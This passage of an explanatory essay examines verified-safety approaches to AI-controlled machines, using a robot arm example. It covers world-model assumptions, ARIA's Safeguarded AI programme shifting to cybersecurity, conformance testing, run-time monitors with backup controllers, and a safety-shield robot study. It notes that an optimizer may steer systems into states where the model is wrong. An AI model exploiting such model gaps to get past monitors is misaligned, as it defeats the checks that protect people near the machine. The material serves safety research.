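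The formula also fits some errors better than others. A wrong mass is wrong at every step, so the relevant number is the probability that the true mass lies outside the range the model allows, and that probability doesn't compound over steps. Errors that occur only in unusual states are harder to handle, because an ε estimated from ordinary operation could be far too low once an optimizer steers the system into those states.

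They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a planner needs a model that is accurate along the path it chooses, whereas a safety proof needs one that includes everything that could happen. For example, a robot could learn to throw a ball accurately even if no one could bound where the ball might land after hitting an unknown object.

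They reply more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world. A world model at least makes these assumptions explicit, so that other people can check them. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. This history supports modelling, but it doesn't show that a model has to give certainty.

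Other defenders point out that physicists already know the laws governing everyday matter, and that engineers can design machines to be easy to verify. The second point seems more useful for the arm. The laws of physics don't specify a particular arm's mass, but a designer can choose a motor too weak to exceed a safe power, which makes the proof much simpler. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of the laws isn't enough, because safety also depends on the starting state.

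The largest public programme based on the idea, Safeguarded AI, has turned towards software. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs it with £59 million. In April 2025, nine teams were working on safety-critical applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). That November, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it would stop funding specialised AI for this work because general models were improving faster than expected. It later cancelled a second funding call for physical applications, although the existing projects continue. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding.

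*Safeguarded AI*, the thesis that programme director Ammann set out in May 2026, moves £18 million into tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. It also drops the original hope of building timely international agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers", an agreement that now looks less likely. The programme ends in late 2027. Its possible applications still include robots in human environments, but cybersecurity comes first.

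ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, not to a failure to model physical systems. Even so, the programme will now probably produce less evidence on whether such proofs work for machines like the arm. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. For the arm, these assumptions include its mass.

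### Checking the model against the machine

A conformance test can expose a wrong mass. Suppose the model allows masses from 9 to 11 kilograms, and the motor gives the resting arm an impulse of 10 newton-seconds. The model predicts a final speed between 0.91 and 1.11 metres per second. The real arm has a mass of 13 kilograms and reaches 0.77 metres per second, so the model fails. Raising the upper mass limit to 14 kilograms lowers the minimum predicted speed to 0.71 metres per second, and the model then passes.

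Passing a finite series of tests doesn't prove conformance, which covers every permitted state and input. The most useful inputs to test are probably the ones an optimizer favours, since they are the most likely to depend on an error in the model. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) cites work that applies conformance methods to robots that touch objects. The theory is harder to apply to AI agents that act on language and behave partly at random. *SimVerity* (2026) notes that such agents don't satisfy the theory's assumptions about dynamics, and instead uses physical smart-home testbeds to measure whether success in a simulator carries over.

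Run-time monitors keep checking after the robot goes into service. Ammann describes a design with a main controller, a monitor that watches it, and a backup controller that can take over. A certificate covers the combined behaviour of all three. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend something similar for self-driving cars, where the monitor would check whether the world model's assumptions still hold.

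*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) tested a verified safety shield on a Hello Robot Stretch 2, a wheeled robot, in a real indoor space. Offline verification had certified 77.1 percent of the possible inputs as safe. In 18 runs with the shield, the robot reached its goal 61.1 percent of the time and never collided. The shield intervened in 7.8 percent of steps. Without the shield, the robot's success rate was the same, but it collided in 27.8 percent of runs. The difference is encouraging, but 18 runs without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15 percent. The guarantee also depends on the safety sensors being properly calibrated.

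An energy balance would make a good monitor for the arm. To reach 1 metre per second on a level path, the real arm needs 6.5 joules of work from its motors, while the model predicts 5. The extra 1.5 joules could mean that the arm is heavier than modelled or that it has more friction. Braking distinguishes the two, because a heavier arm delivers the extra energy to the brake, while energy lost to friction never reaches it. If the arm gains more energy than its motors supplied, something missing from the model must be providing it.

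The monitor detects such a source only after it has begun to act. If the forgotten spring releases its 2 joules in a hundredth of a second and the brake takes a tenth of a second to respond, the arm can hit someone with the extra energy before it slows. The safety margin therefore has to cover the energy an unmodelled source could add before the backup controller takes effect.
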